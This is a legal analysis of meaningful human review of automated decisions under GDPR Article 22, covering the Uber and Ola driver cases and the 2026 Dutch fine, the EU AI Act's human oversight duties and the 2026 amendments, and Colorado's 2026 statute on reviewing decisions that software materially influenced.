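Article 150 of the Dutch Code of Civil Procedure generally requires a party that relies on a fact to prove it. The drivers alleged that no human had made a real decision, but they could not know what had happened in an office in Kraków. The Court of Appeal expected Uber to give a reasoned answer to this allegation. Uber gave no such answer for three of the drivers, so the court accepted their allegation without requiring proof.

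In slides on Zwenneblog (2023), a law professor at Leiden asked whether the court had partly reversed the burden of proof. The court could have reached its decision without formally doing so, because Dutch courts often expect the party that holds the relevant facts to dispute a claim in detail, and the GDPR requires a controller to be able to demonstrate compliance. The practical effect is similar, though, because a company that cannot describe what its reviewer did is likely to lose, even if the reviewer was conscientious.

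This puts a driver in a better position than many of the consumers who have sued SCHUFA, because Uber ran both the software and the risk team and could not claim ignorance of how its staff had used the software's output.

### Which automated acts were serious enough

Closing a driver's account ends their contract and income, so it was easy to show that the effect was serious. The courts found it harder to assess software that affects earnings a little at a time.

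The District Court held that Uber's matching of drivers to passengers did not affect drivers significantly, but that Ola's deductions from drivers' pay for rides Ola considered invalid did. Software made these deductions without human involvement, and the court ordered Ola to explain the logic behind them. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation. Ola also assigned drivers a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile", which the court regarded as profiling but not as decisions under Article 22.

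The Court of Appeal took a broader view and largely granted the drivers' requests. The table shows how the main findings differed and includes the Dutch data protection authority's August 2026 decision to fine Uber.

| Automated act | Met the Article 22 test | Did not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent closure of an account for suspected fraud (Uber) | Court of Appeal, for three drivers | District Court for all four drivers, and Court of Appeal for one, because of human involvement |
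| Temporary suspension for suspected fraud (Uber) | Dutch data protection authority, 2026 | District Court, because the effect was too slight |
| Allocation of rides (Uber) | Court of Appeal | District Court, because the effect was too slight |
| Price calculation and driver ratings (Uber) | Court of Appeal | |
| Fraud probability score (Ola) | Court of Appeal | District Court |
| Deductions from pay (Ola) | District Court | |

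In a much larger case, the Dutch foundation WIE International is suing Uber over ride allocation and pricing, on behalf of drivers who have worked in any of seven countries since December 2020. Its summary of the claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, argues that both breach Article 22. The foundation's economic consultants estimate that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset now earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. No court has yet assessed these figures. If the claim succeeds, Uber could not cure the breach by adding a fraud team, because no one could plausibly review each fare before the software offers it.

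### Whether explanations help fraudsters

Uber objected that the information the drivers wanted would reveal trade secrets about its fraud detection, and that drivers could then evade the system and competitors could copy it. This is a reasonable concern. For example, if drivers learned that the software flags anyone who cancels four trips in an hour, some would cancel only three.

The Court of Appeal did not accept trade secrecy as a reason to disclose nothing. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the three judgments, Metikoš (2023) explains that the companies had to disclose the factors behind a decision and their respective weight "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. Partial disclosure would still protect the companies' secrets. For example, Uber might have to tell a driver that unexplained detours had counted heavily, but not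 how long a detour has to be before the software reacts.

In October 2023 the District Court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for withholding the explanation it owed two of the drivers, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

The ruling also gives companies a reason to emphasise the role of their human reviewers. The Court of Appeal limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions, so plaintiff 3, who had received an interview, had no right to an explanation of the software's logic. Metikoš criticises this limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. Austria's data protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020, granting a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated.

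### The fine of 2026

The Dutch authority's case against Uber began when 171 French drivers went to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL. The CNIL worked with the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The fine, announced on 21 August 2026, was €824,990,000. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts that at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025. The fine covers conduct between 2018 and 2022, including a failure to inform drivers properly about the automated decisions.

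According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the authority found no human intervention in two kinds of decision. Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings, sometimes permanently.

Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it had never automated a permanent deactivation, and that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, 2026, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). According to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), Uber stopped suspending drivers automatically for suspected fraud in 2021 and deactivating them over ratings in 2022.

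The appeal may settle whether a temporary suspension is serious enough for Article 22. Uber can cite the District Court's view that a short block is not serious enough. The authority responds that a suspended driver immediately loses all income from the platform. The length of the suspensions should matter a good deal, since a driver loses far less income in an hour offline than in a fortnight.

Platforms can also argue that they have to deal with fraud at scale. A company that arranges millions of rides cannot have staff inspect each one, and a suspected fraudster can keep taking money while a case awaits review. This is a good argument for letting software raise alerts, and perhaps for a short automatic block followed by a prompt human check, but not for automating permanent deactivations over ratings. If a reviewer spent half an hour on each of the 126 drivers, the work would take 63 hours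 a year. Uber cites the small number of drivers to argue that the fine is disproportionate, but with so few drivers, human review would probably have cost little.

### Foodinho, Hamburg and Austria

Other regulators have mostly dealt with companies that offered people too little after an automated decision, and less often with inadequate human review before one.

In June 2021 the Italian data protection authority, Garante Privacy, fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, €2.6 million. Foodinho scored its couriers and let those with higher scores book working hours first, so a low score could leave a courier with less work. The authority found that Foodinho had not properly explained the system to couriers and had no adequate procedure for them to obtain human intervention or contest a result.

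The authority opened a second investigation after a courier died while making a delivery in Florence in 2022. Italian newspapers reported that the platform later sent him a message closing his account for breach of its terms. Inspectors visited several times between December 2022 and July 2023 (Garante Privacy, 2024). The authority fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 couriers. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) lists several problems, including standardised messages to couriers whose accounts the company had blocked or deactivated. The breaches went well beyond automated decisions, but they included one of Article 22(3), which covers human intervention and the right to contest a decision, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines.

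In Hamburg, a financial company used software to refuse credit cards to several customers with good credit records. The city's data protection commissioner fined it €492,000 for not adequately explaining the refusals when customers asked about them, as announced in HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). The company did not claim that a person had made the decisions. It accepted the fine, which the commissioner had reduced considerably because the company cooperated and worked to improve its procedures.

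In September 2025, Austria's data protection authority applied Article 22 to a supplier of credit scores, as the Court of Justice had done in SCHUFA. An energy company had automatically rejected a customer after the credit agency KSV1870 sent it a risk indicator. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reports that the authority ruled that the agency had made a prohibited automated decision by calculating and sending the indicator, and immediately restricted the processing.

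The Dutch appeal judgment is the best case law on nominal involvement because it is the only one that examines in any detail a process in which people reviewed decisions but may not have affected them, although it is one court's ruling on four drivers.

### Signs of a nominal review

The Court of Appeal started from the standard in WP251. The Dutch authority added detail in draft guidance that it put out for consultation in March 2025. According to PPC Land, the draft requires reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule the software and to use that authority when warranted. It also recognises that time pressure can undermine a review.

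| Sign of real involvement | In the Uber appeal | In guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the result | Uber's employees formally took the final decision, but this was not enough | WP251 and the Dutch draft |
| Competence | Part of the WP251 standard from which the court started | WP251 |
| Access to the underlying data | Uber's protocols required staff to look beyond the software's information, but Uber did not show what difference this made | WP251 |
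| Contact with the affected person | Decisive for plaintiff 3, and missing for the other three | WP251, for human intervention after a decision |
| Enough time | Not a ground of the decision | The Dutch draft |
| A record of the reasoning | Not a separate requirement, but Uber could not explain how its staff had influenced the decisions | WP251 tells controllers to document the extent of human involvement |
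| Actual changes of outcome | The court noted the lack of examples and figures, but set no minimum rate | The Dutch draft, which expects reviewers to overrule the software when warranted |

If the rejected payroll clerk applicant sued the logistics company, a policy requiring recruiters to read every CV would be no better as evidence than Uber's protocols. Figures showing that recruiters often shortlist people with low scores would help the company but would not prove that anyone had opened her file. The most useful evidence would be about her own application, such as a dated note from the recruiter explaining why four years of payroll work did not outweigh the score of 58.

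## The EU AI Act: oversight designed into high-risk systems

In the Uber appeal, the court examined what employees had done about four drivers. The AI Act's rules on human oversight instead concern the system as a whole, and they start while the vendor is still designing it. They apply only to high-risk systems.

### What makes a system high-risk

Article 6 of the Act makes a system high-risk in two situations. The first is where the AI is a regulated product that needs an independent assessment before sale, such as a medical device or a lift, or is a safety component of one. The second depends on a list of uses in Annex III and covers most of the software that makes or informs decisions about people.

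Annex III lists specific high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. The entry on essential services covers credit scoring, life and health insurance pricing, and eligibility for public benefits, but not private renting. Software that ranks applicants for a flat is therefore high-risk only if it also does something on the list, such as assessing their creditworthiness.

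A vendor has to answer four questions before it puts a product on the market:

1. Is it an AI system? The software must infer how to produce its output, so a filter that only applies rules a person wrote may not count.
2. Does its intended purpose include a use in Annex III?
3. If so, does one of the four exemptions in Article 6(3) apply?
4. Does the system profile people? If it does, no exemption is available.

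Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement doesn't affect whether a system's purpose is on the list of high-risk uses. How people use the output may help a vendor show that the system's task is only preparatory, but requiring a person to approve each result is not enough by itself to take the system out of the high-risk category.

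The intended purpose is the use that the vendor describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The European Commission would treat a general-purpose chatbot as high-risk if these documents present it as broadly useful and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A line in the terms of service excluding those uses is not enough if the vendor's own examples promote them.

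If the vendor really does exclude hiring as a use of its chatbot and a recruiter at the logistics company pastes in CVs to rank candidates anyway, Article 25 can make the company the provider. The company could then be responsible for the design of a product it did not build.

### The exemptions, and why profiling rules them out

Article 6(3) exempts a system that has a listed use but poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Four kinds of task qualify, and the Commission reads them narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. The examples below come from its draft guidelines.

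| Exempt task | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving the result of completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished document | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing completed benefit decisions with earlier ones, for a person to review | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
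| Preparing for an assessment | Giving a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome in a specific case |

A system that profiles people is always high-risk if its use is on the Act's high-risk list, even if its task would otherwise be exempt. The Act borrows the GDPR's definition of profiling, so a system profiles people only if it evaluates something about them. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it can be done without predicting or judging anything about them.

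The exemptions are meant for software that organises a file, whereas profiling produces a judgment about the person in the file. The SCHUFA case showed that a score can decide the outcome before anyone looks at the file. Under the rule on profiling, authorities do not have to prove that this happens with each product, even if a vendor plausibly describes its reliability score as mere preparation for an interview.

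The rule also protects people other than the applicants. The European Commission gives the example of software that checks whether hiring decisions depart from a company's usual pattern. The software can be exempt if it analyses anonymised records of completed decisions, but not if it evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who made them.

### Two CV tools

The logistics company's screening tool is an AI system because it infers a score from each CV. Its vendor sells it to analyse job applications and evaluate candidates, and Annex III lists both uses. A score out of 100 is a value judgment about a candidate, so the tool does more than a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The tool could not be exempt in any case, because it profiles candidates by using personal data to predict how well they would do the job.

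The tool is therefore high-risk, even if a recruiter makes the final choice. One of the Commission's examples is a ranking tool whose users "retain discretion to review, override, or supplement" its recommendations. The Commission classifies it as high-risk because the rankings are still a primary input to the decision.

Suppose the company also buys a tool that reads CVs in any layout and copies the employers, dates and qualifications into a database that recruiters can search. The Commission's draft includes a very similar tool. It places the tool within the listed use because it handles job applications, but exempts it because it has no material effect on whom the company selects. The draft is inconsistent about the ground for the exemption, since it calls the work a narrow procedural task but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks. Either ground would be enough, and the rule on profiling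 does not apply because the tool does not evaluate anyone.

The vendor of the exempt tool must still document why it considers the tool exempt and register it in an EU database. The amending law of July 2026 shortened the registration form but still requires registration.

A small change to the product could end the exemption. If the vendor adds a feature that puts the most promising CVs at the top, the tool starts to evaluate candidates. If the vendor combines the tool with the screening software in one product, the Commission would assess the two as a single system. Errors by an exempt tool can still harm applicants. If the tool drops four years of payroll work while copying a CV, it could keep the applicant out of every search a recruiter runs, and the Act's oversight rules would not apply.

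### What the vendor has to build

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse.

The European Commission's *Article 14* lets a provider use either or both of two kinds of oversight measure. The provider can build a measure into the system, such as a display of what lowered a candidate's score or a button that restores a rejected candidate. It can also identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as a weekly check of rejected CVs by a trained recruiter. The measures must suit the system's risks, degree of autonomy and context of use.

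The provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people who oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
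- intervene in its operation, or stop it safely

For the screening tool, this might mean telling recruiters that the software handles unfamiliar job titles badly and that a score of 58 does not mean a 58% chance of success in the job. Stopping the tool safely might mean pausing the rejection emails without losing the applications.

Some of these abilities are easier to check than others. An inspector can open the software and see whether a recruiter is able to reverse a rejection, but it is much harder to establish whether the recruiter is aware of automation bias. The provider has to support that awareness but does not have to show that recruiters rely on the score any less, and knowing about the bias may not be enough to overcome it.

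Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, typically by comparing their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. If a football stadium lawfully uses such a system to find banned fans, two people must confirm a match before the stewards turn anyone away.

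EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A mistaken match can be especially harmful in those settings because it may lead to arrest or detention.

### What the deployer has to do

The provider passes on its knowledge of the system through the instructions for use. Article 13 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the AI Act as originally adopted, requires these to include the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm, the oversight measures and whatever the deployer needs to interpret the output. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups of people. An employer could learn, for example, that the tool is less accurate for people who trained abroad.

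Under Article 26, the deployer must:

- use the system in accordance with the instructions
- assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and if it may present a risk, stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them
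- inform workers and their representatives before using the system in the workplace
- tell people when it uses a system listed in Annex III to make or help make decisions about them

The logistics company would therefore have to tell the payroll clerk applicant that it uses the screening tool. It would also have to assign someone with the necessary authority to oversee the tool. A junior recruiter who can technically restore a candidate but needs a director's permission each time may lack that authority.

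Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. The assessment covers who the system will affect, how it could harm them, how the deployer will carry out human oversight, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer must report the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

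A public hospital that used the screening tool would have to do this assessment, but the logistics company would not. Both may need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. The July 2026 amendment lets a deployer reuse relevant parts of that document.

### Oversight without review of every decision

The AI Act does not generally require a person to review each decision that a high-risk system makes or informs. Article 14 covers what overseers are able to do and Article 26 covers who they are, but neither sets how often they must review individual cases. The main exceptions involve remote biometric identification, for which the Act requires the two-person check and forbids any decision with an adverse legal effect on someone if it is based solely on a match from a police system.

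Suppose the logistics company lets its tool send rejection emails to the 360 applicants with the lowest scores. A trained analyst watches the rejection rate, reads 20 of the rejected CVs the next morning, and can reverse any rejection or pause the tool. She knows the tool's weaknesses and can see what lowered each score.

The analyst has all five abilities in Article 14. They include the power to "reverse" an output, so she can exercise some of them after the emails have gone out. The arrangement could well satisfy the AI Act. But nobody considered any of the 360 applications before the software rejected them, and nobody ever reads 340 of them. The rejections are solely automated decisions under the GDPR, so the company needs one of the grounds that Article 22 permits.

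An authority might still find that reading 20 CVs is not effective oversight of a tool that can deny people a job. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) concentrates on oversight while a system is running, because an operator can then intervene before an output takes effect. A one-day delay between the score and the email would let the analyst intervene, but the rejections would be human decisions only if she considered each application.

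Conversely, even if a recruiter's careful reading means Article 22 does not apply to the decisions, the vendor still breaches the AI Act if it has not explained the tool's limitations or provided a way to stop it.

A company cannot use compliance with the AI Act as a defence under the GDPR, or vice versa. The AI Act leaves the GDPR's rules on personal data in place, with a few specific exceptions, such as permission to use sensitive data to detect bias. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) notes that data protection law and the AI Act provide for human intervention "in different contexts".

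A duty to review every decision can still arise indirectly. If the vendor's instructions require a recruiter to read each rejected CV, an employer that ignores them breaches Article 26. This gives vendors some power over their customers' staffing. A vendor may be tempted to prescribe extensive human checking instead of improving its software, and the buyer may discover this only after signing the contract.

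### Explanations and penalties

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of almost any high-risk system listed in Annex III. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

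The Article 86 right to an explanation applies even if the decision is not solely automated. Annex III covers software used to end a working relationship, so the right could help someone like the interviewed Uber driver, who had no right to an explanation under the GDPR. Article 86 does not apply where EU law already gives an equivalent right, so the GDPR remains the main basis for explanations of solely automated decisions.

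Article 86 provides only an explanation. If the employer tells the applicant that the tool ignored four years of her experience, she would need the GDPR's right to human intervention, or another right under national law, to have anyone reopen her application. She can also complain to the market surveillance authority, which can investigate the vendor and the employer but does not hear appeals from job applicants.

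Providers that break the rules on system design and deployers that breach Article 26 face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures, so a company with a turnover of €40 million could pay at most €1.2 million. The amendment extended this lower limit to somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps. The GDPR allows higher fines for breaches of its Article 22, up to €20 million or 4% of turnover.

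Articles 27 and 86 are not on the list of duties that carry the €15 million fine. Each member state must set its own penalties for breaching them, and these may vary. The amendment created a partial exception for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises companies whose AI systems run on their own general-purpose models. The Office can impose the fine when these companies breach any provision that applies to them. For example, it would usually supervise a model developer that sold a hiring tool built on its own model, while a national authority would supervise an unrelated employer that bought the tool.

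### Filling in the vague words

Much of this is open to interpretation because the Act does not specify when people can "effectively" oversee a system, what competence is "necessary" or how much oversight is "proportionate". The vendor of a hiring tool interprets these terms first because it assesses its own compliance. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an assessment by an outside body.

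The European Commission's draft guidelines cover only which systems are high-risk, so they do not settle these questions. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the duties of providers and deployers. Neither set will bind the courts. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026, and the Commission said it would adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance software company Secure Privacy.

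A technical standard may give vendors more detail. If a provider follows a European standard whose reference the Commission has published in the Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. A draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was open for public comment until 7 October 2026, according to the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) listing from DIN, Germany's standards body. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft contains requirements and guidance, is not specific to any sector and is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market.

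This scope limits how useful the standard is to an employer. It could help a vendor decide what form an override function must take, but a general standard is unlikely to specify how many rejected CVs a recruiter should read. It will also be less useful on the recruiter's "necessary competence", because Article 26 makes that the deployer's responsibility.

The EDPS has been more concrete about working conditions, although its 2025 paper is not intended as a legal interpretation. It considers oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. It adopts four conditions from Sterz and colleagues (2024): the operator needs a means of intervening, enough information to evaluate the system's decisions, real freedom to override them, and intentions that suit the role.

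The AI Act has provisions that correspond to the first three of these conditions, but none that directly addresses the operator's intentions. This gap matters if an employer rewards recruiters for filling jobs quickly. A recruiter might have the right training and a working override button, but no reason to spend ten minutes on a candidate with a low score.

Staff may have the authority to override a system formally but not in practice, as happened in Poland's public employment service. Between 2014 and 2019, the service used software to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers could officially override the category, but according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Under Article 26, a regulator could reasonably conclude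 that such advisers lacked both authority and support.

The EDPS's 2026 checklist turns these ideas into points an organisation can verify, including whether an overseer's job description expressly mentions the power to override, whether overseers can halt the system without reprisal, and whether they have a maximum workload per shift. The EDPS also suggests recording every override, auditing a sample of decisions and occasionally inserting deliberate errors to see whether staff notice them.

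The EDPS adds that a system that needs frequent human correction should not be used until its developer has fixed it. A high override rate is evidence that recruiters are exercising judgment, but it may also show that the employer bought a bad tool, so an authority would have to examine the overridden cases.

### Whether anyone can enforce the duty

Legal scholars doubt that these duties are precise enough to enforce. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier focus on the requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias. They point out that the Act places this duty mainly on providers, although the deployer's working environment can also cause the bias. They also question how an authority could prove a breach, and whether the law should regulate the bias itself rather than only require awareness of it.

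*Human oversight of AI systems*, a practitioner article in the Polish legal newsletter In Principle, finds that the Act clearly calls for oversight in general but is much less clear about the specific duties of companies that use AI. This vagueness could leave a careful employer unsure whether it complies, even after spending heavily on reviewers. It could also let a careless employer argue that it had no way of knowing what the law required.

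However, there are good reasons for the general wording. The same article has to work for exam marking, credit scoring and border control, and a fixed rule, such as ten minutes of human attention per case, would be excessive for some systems and inadequate for others. Courts also regularly apply general standards. In the Uber case, the Dutch judges had only a broad test of meaningful human involvement, and they could apply it once they looked at what Uber could show.

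In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests that organisations draw on experience with the GDPR when they plan their oversight. The authorities' guidance on Article 22 of the GDPR helps explain what authority and competence mean. It is less useful for deciding how closely to watch a system whose individual decisions nobody reviews, because Article 22 is about whether a person took part in a particular decision.

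The duty is probably enforceable in clear cases. An authority could fine a vendor whose product has no way to override a score, or an employer that has assigned nobody to oversee the tool. Fining the logistics company would be much harder, because its analyst is trained and can stop the tool but reads only 20 of 360 rejected CVs. Until the Commission or a court gives more guidance, the company can best protect itself by recording why it chose that number and what the analyst found.

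### What changed in 2026

The European Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus on AI on 16 June 2026, and the Council adopted it on 29 June. The Official Journal published it on 24 July. The law postponed the high-risk rules for the uses in Annex III by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The EU justified the delay mainly by citing late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

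The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14, 26 or 86. It changed Article 27 only to let deployers reuse their data protection assessments and to simplify the questionnaire that the AI Office must prepare for them. But three changes elsewhere in the Act affect human oversight.

The Commission can now limit several requirements, including those in Article 14, for AI in certain regulated products if other EU product law gives at least equivalent protection. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. The change does not affect hiring or credit-scoring tools, which are high-risk because of Annex III.

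The general duty to train staff in the use of AI is also weaker. Companies must now help their employees develop AI literacy but do not have to guarantee any particular level of it. But Article 26 still requires those who oversee a high-risk system to have the necessary competence and training.

The amendment also requires the Commission to write guidelines on Article 26, in addition to those already due on Article 14. Member states must take the Commission's guidelines into account when they set and apply penalties, which should make the vague wording somewhat easier to enforce.

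The Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the amending law, this exemption covers a system's type and model, so a vendor that lawfully sells one copy in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies without meeting the new requirements. The exemption also applies to deployers, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

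A private employer could therefore use an old screening tool for years without any oversight duties under the AI Act. But many vendors update their software often, and a new scoring model might well be a significant change. The Act does not list which updates count as significant, so an employer that buys a tool before December 2027 cannot be sure how long the exemption will last.

It is less clear when the right to an explanation in Article 86 applies. The amendment postponed only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a different chapter, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right depends on the system being high-risk, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply to hiring tools until December 2027. The applicant for the payroll clerk job therefore probably cannot rely on Article 86 yet. If the company keeps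 using an old version of the tool, she may not be able to rely on it after December 2027 either.

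## Colorado: when a person can demand human review

Colorado's statute generally requires an employer to reconsider a rejected applicant if software materially influenced the decision and she asks for a review. The AI Act can entitle her to an explanation, but it does not require anyone to reconsider the decision. If an employer's recruiters make the final choice, whether it owes her anything under Colorado's statute depends on whether software materially influenced that choice.

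### The 2024 Act and its repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205, known as the Colorado AI Act, on 17 May 2024. The act would have let a person appeal an adverse decision if a high-risk AI system made it or was a substantial factor in it. The appeal would have included human review where technically feasible. Mondaq's *Understanding The Colorado AI Act* explains that an output was a substantial factor if it assisted in making the decision and could alter the outcome. An employer could therefore have owed an appeal even if the output had not changed the decision.

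The appeal was a small part of the Act, which would also have required companies using high-risk systems to run risk-management programmes, assess the systems' impact and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. These duties worried employers from the start, and the legislature never let them take effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* began as a bill on transparency for algorithmic systems in a special session in August 2025. Legislators could not agree on new rules, so they used the bill to postpone the Act's start from 1 February 2026 to 30 June 2026.

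In March 2026 a state work group, with Polis's backing, proposed a replacement for the Act, according to Law and the Workplace's *Colorado Takes a Major Step Towards Rewriting Its AI Law* (2026). By late April xAI was challenging the Act in federal court, and on 14 May Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repealed it.

The new statute drops the earlier act's risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care, as Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) notes. But it reaches further in one respect because it has no exemption for small businesses, as National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) notes. A landlord with a dozen flats who uses software to score prospective tenants therefore has the same basic duties as a national chain.

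### Six conditions for a review

A person can demand a review only if all of the following are true:

1. The software is ADMT. It processes personal data and uses computation to produce an output, such as a score, that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual.
2. The decision belongs to a covered domain, which means education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, or essential government services and benefits.
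3. The decision is consequential. It concerns the person's access to something in that domain, their selection or pay, or a price or other terms likely to restrict their access.
4. The output materially influenced the decision.
5. The person had an adverse outcome, such as a refusal or materially worse terms.
6. The person asks for a review.

Colorado's definition of ADMT does not mention artificial intelligence and requires only that the technology compute. It can therefore cover a filter that only applies rules a person wrote, which may fall outside the AI Act because it does not infer anything.

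The employment domain covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship. A ride-hailing driver who is genuinely an independent contractor therefore probably could not use the Colorado right to contest a closed account, although Uber's drivers in Amsterdam could invoke Article 22. An applicant does not have to live in Colorado. If the logistics company does business in the state and the payroll job is in Denver, an applicant from Kansas has the same rights as a local one.

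According to the Colorado General Assembly, an output materially influences a decision if it is "a non-de minimis factor that is used in making a consequential decision" and "affects the outcome of a consequential decision". An output can affect the outcome by ranking or scoring people, recommending a result, limiting the available choices or otherwise significantly changing how the company decides. The definition excludes incidental, trivial and clerical uses.

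The second part has two possible readings. Under the first, a ranking that a recruiter used might be enough, because the statute lists ranking as a way of affecting an outcome. Under the second, the ranking must have changed the result, so it had no material influence on the decision if the recruiter would have rejected the applicant anyway. The words "affects the outcome" fit this stricter reading better, but it would require an applicant or the state to prove what the recruiter would have done without the ranking.

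Neither reading exempts decisions made by a person. Software that only guides or assists a decision is still ADMT, so the law can cover a tool even when a recruiter has the final say. The recruiter's actions can still be evidence that the tool's output had little or no influence on him.

### The exclusions that matter most

The statute excludes calculators, databases, spell-checkers and similar tools, along with spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning. It also excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review.

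The law does not cover a chatbot that gives consumers information or recommendations, as long as nobody has marketed, configured or intended it for consequential decisions and its acceptable use policy prohibits using its content for them. A policy alone would not protect an employer that deliberately set up a chatbot to rank applicants.

Advertising, customer service triage and routine scheduling are not consequential decisions. Activities relating to fraud prevention are also excluded, so if a bank freezes an account because software flagged a payment, the customer may have no right to a review under the statute. The exclusion mentions identity checks, monitoring and "reporting controls required under state or federal law", and it is unclear whether "required under state or federal law" limits the whole exclusion or only the reporting controls.

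Some organisations are largely exempt, whatever software they use. Most of the statute does not apply to hospitals, health plans and others covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, except when they hire people or use a covered tool to assess patients for financial assistance. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate law on algorithms count as complying with the statute in their insurance business, but they must follow it when they hire.

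Mondaq reports that the attorney general's office, in a letter accompanying its October draft rules, took the position that the statute does not apply to state and local governments. On this view, if a state agency refuses a resident benefits because of a software score, the resident cannot demand a review under the statute, even though public benefits are a covered domain. The statute would apply to benefits decisions only when some other organisation makes them.

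### How the attorney general defined influence

The legislature allowed the attorney general to clarify what counts as material influence through "presumptions, illustrative examples, and objective indicators". A presumption is an assumption that stands until someone produces enough evidence against it. The Colorado Attorney General offered two possible standards in the *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published on 11 August, and asked the public to choose between them.

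Both contained the same presumption. An output such as a score or ranking would be presumed influential if it met three conditions:

- it concerned the individual
- the decision-maker reviewed it, or it screened what the decision-maker saw
- it was consistent with the outcome

The presumption would arise if the recruiter rejected an applicant who scored 58, but not one who scored 91, because in the second case the recruiter evidently went against the software.

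The standards differed on how large a factor had to be and on what an employer could say in reply.

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| When an output is too minor to count | Its impact was only trifling, trivial or incidental | It was not a substantial factor, for example because independent factors mattered much more |
| Evidence against the presumption | The decision-maker recorded a judgment before the output was available, never saw the output, decided against it, or applied another documented and consistent criterion | The decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the outcome, and had the authority and understanding to decide on that basis |

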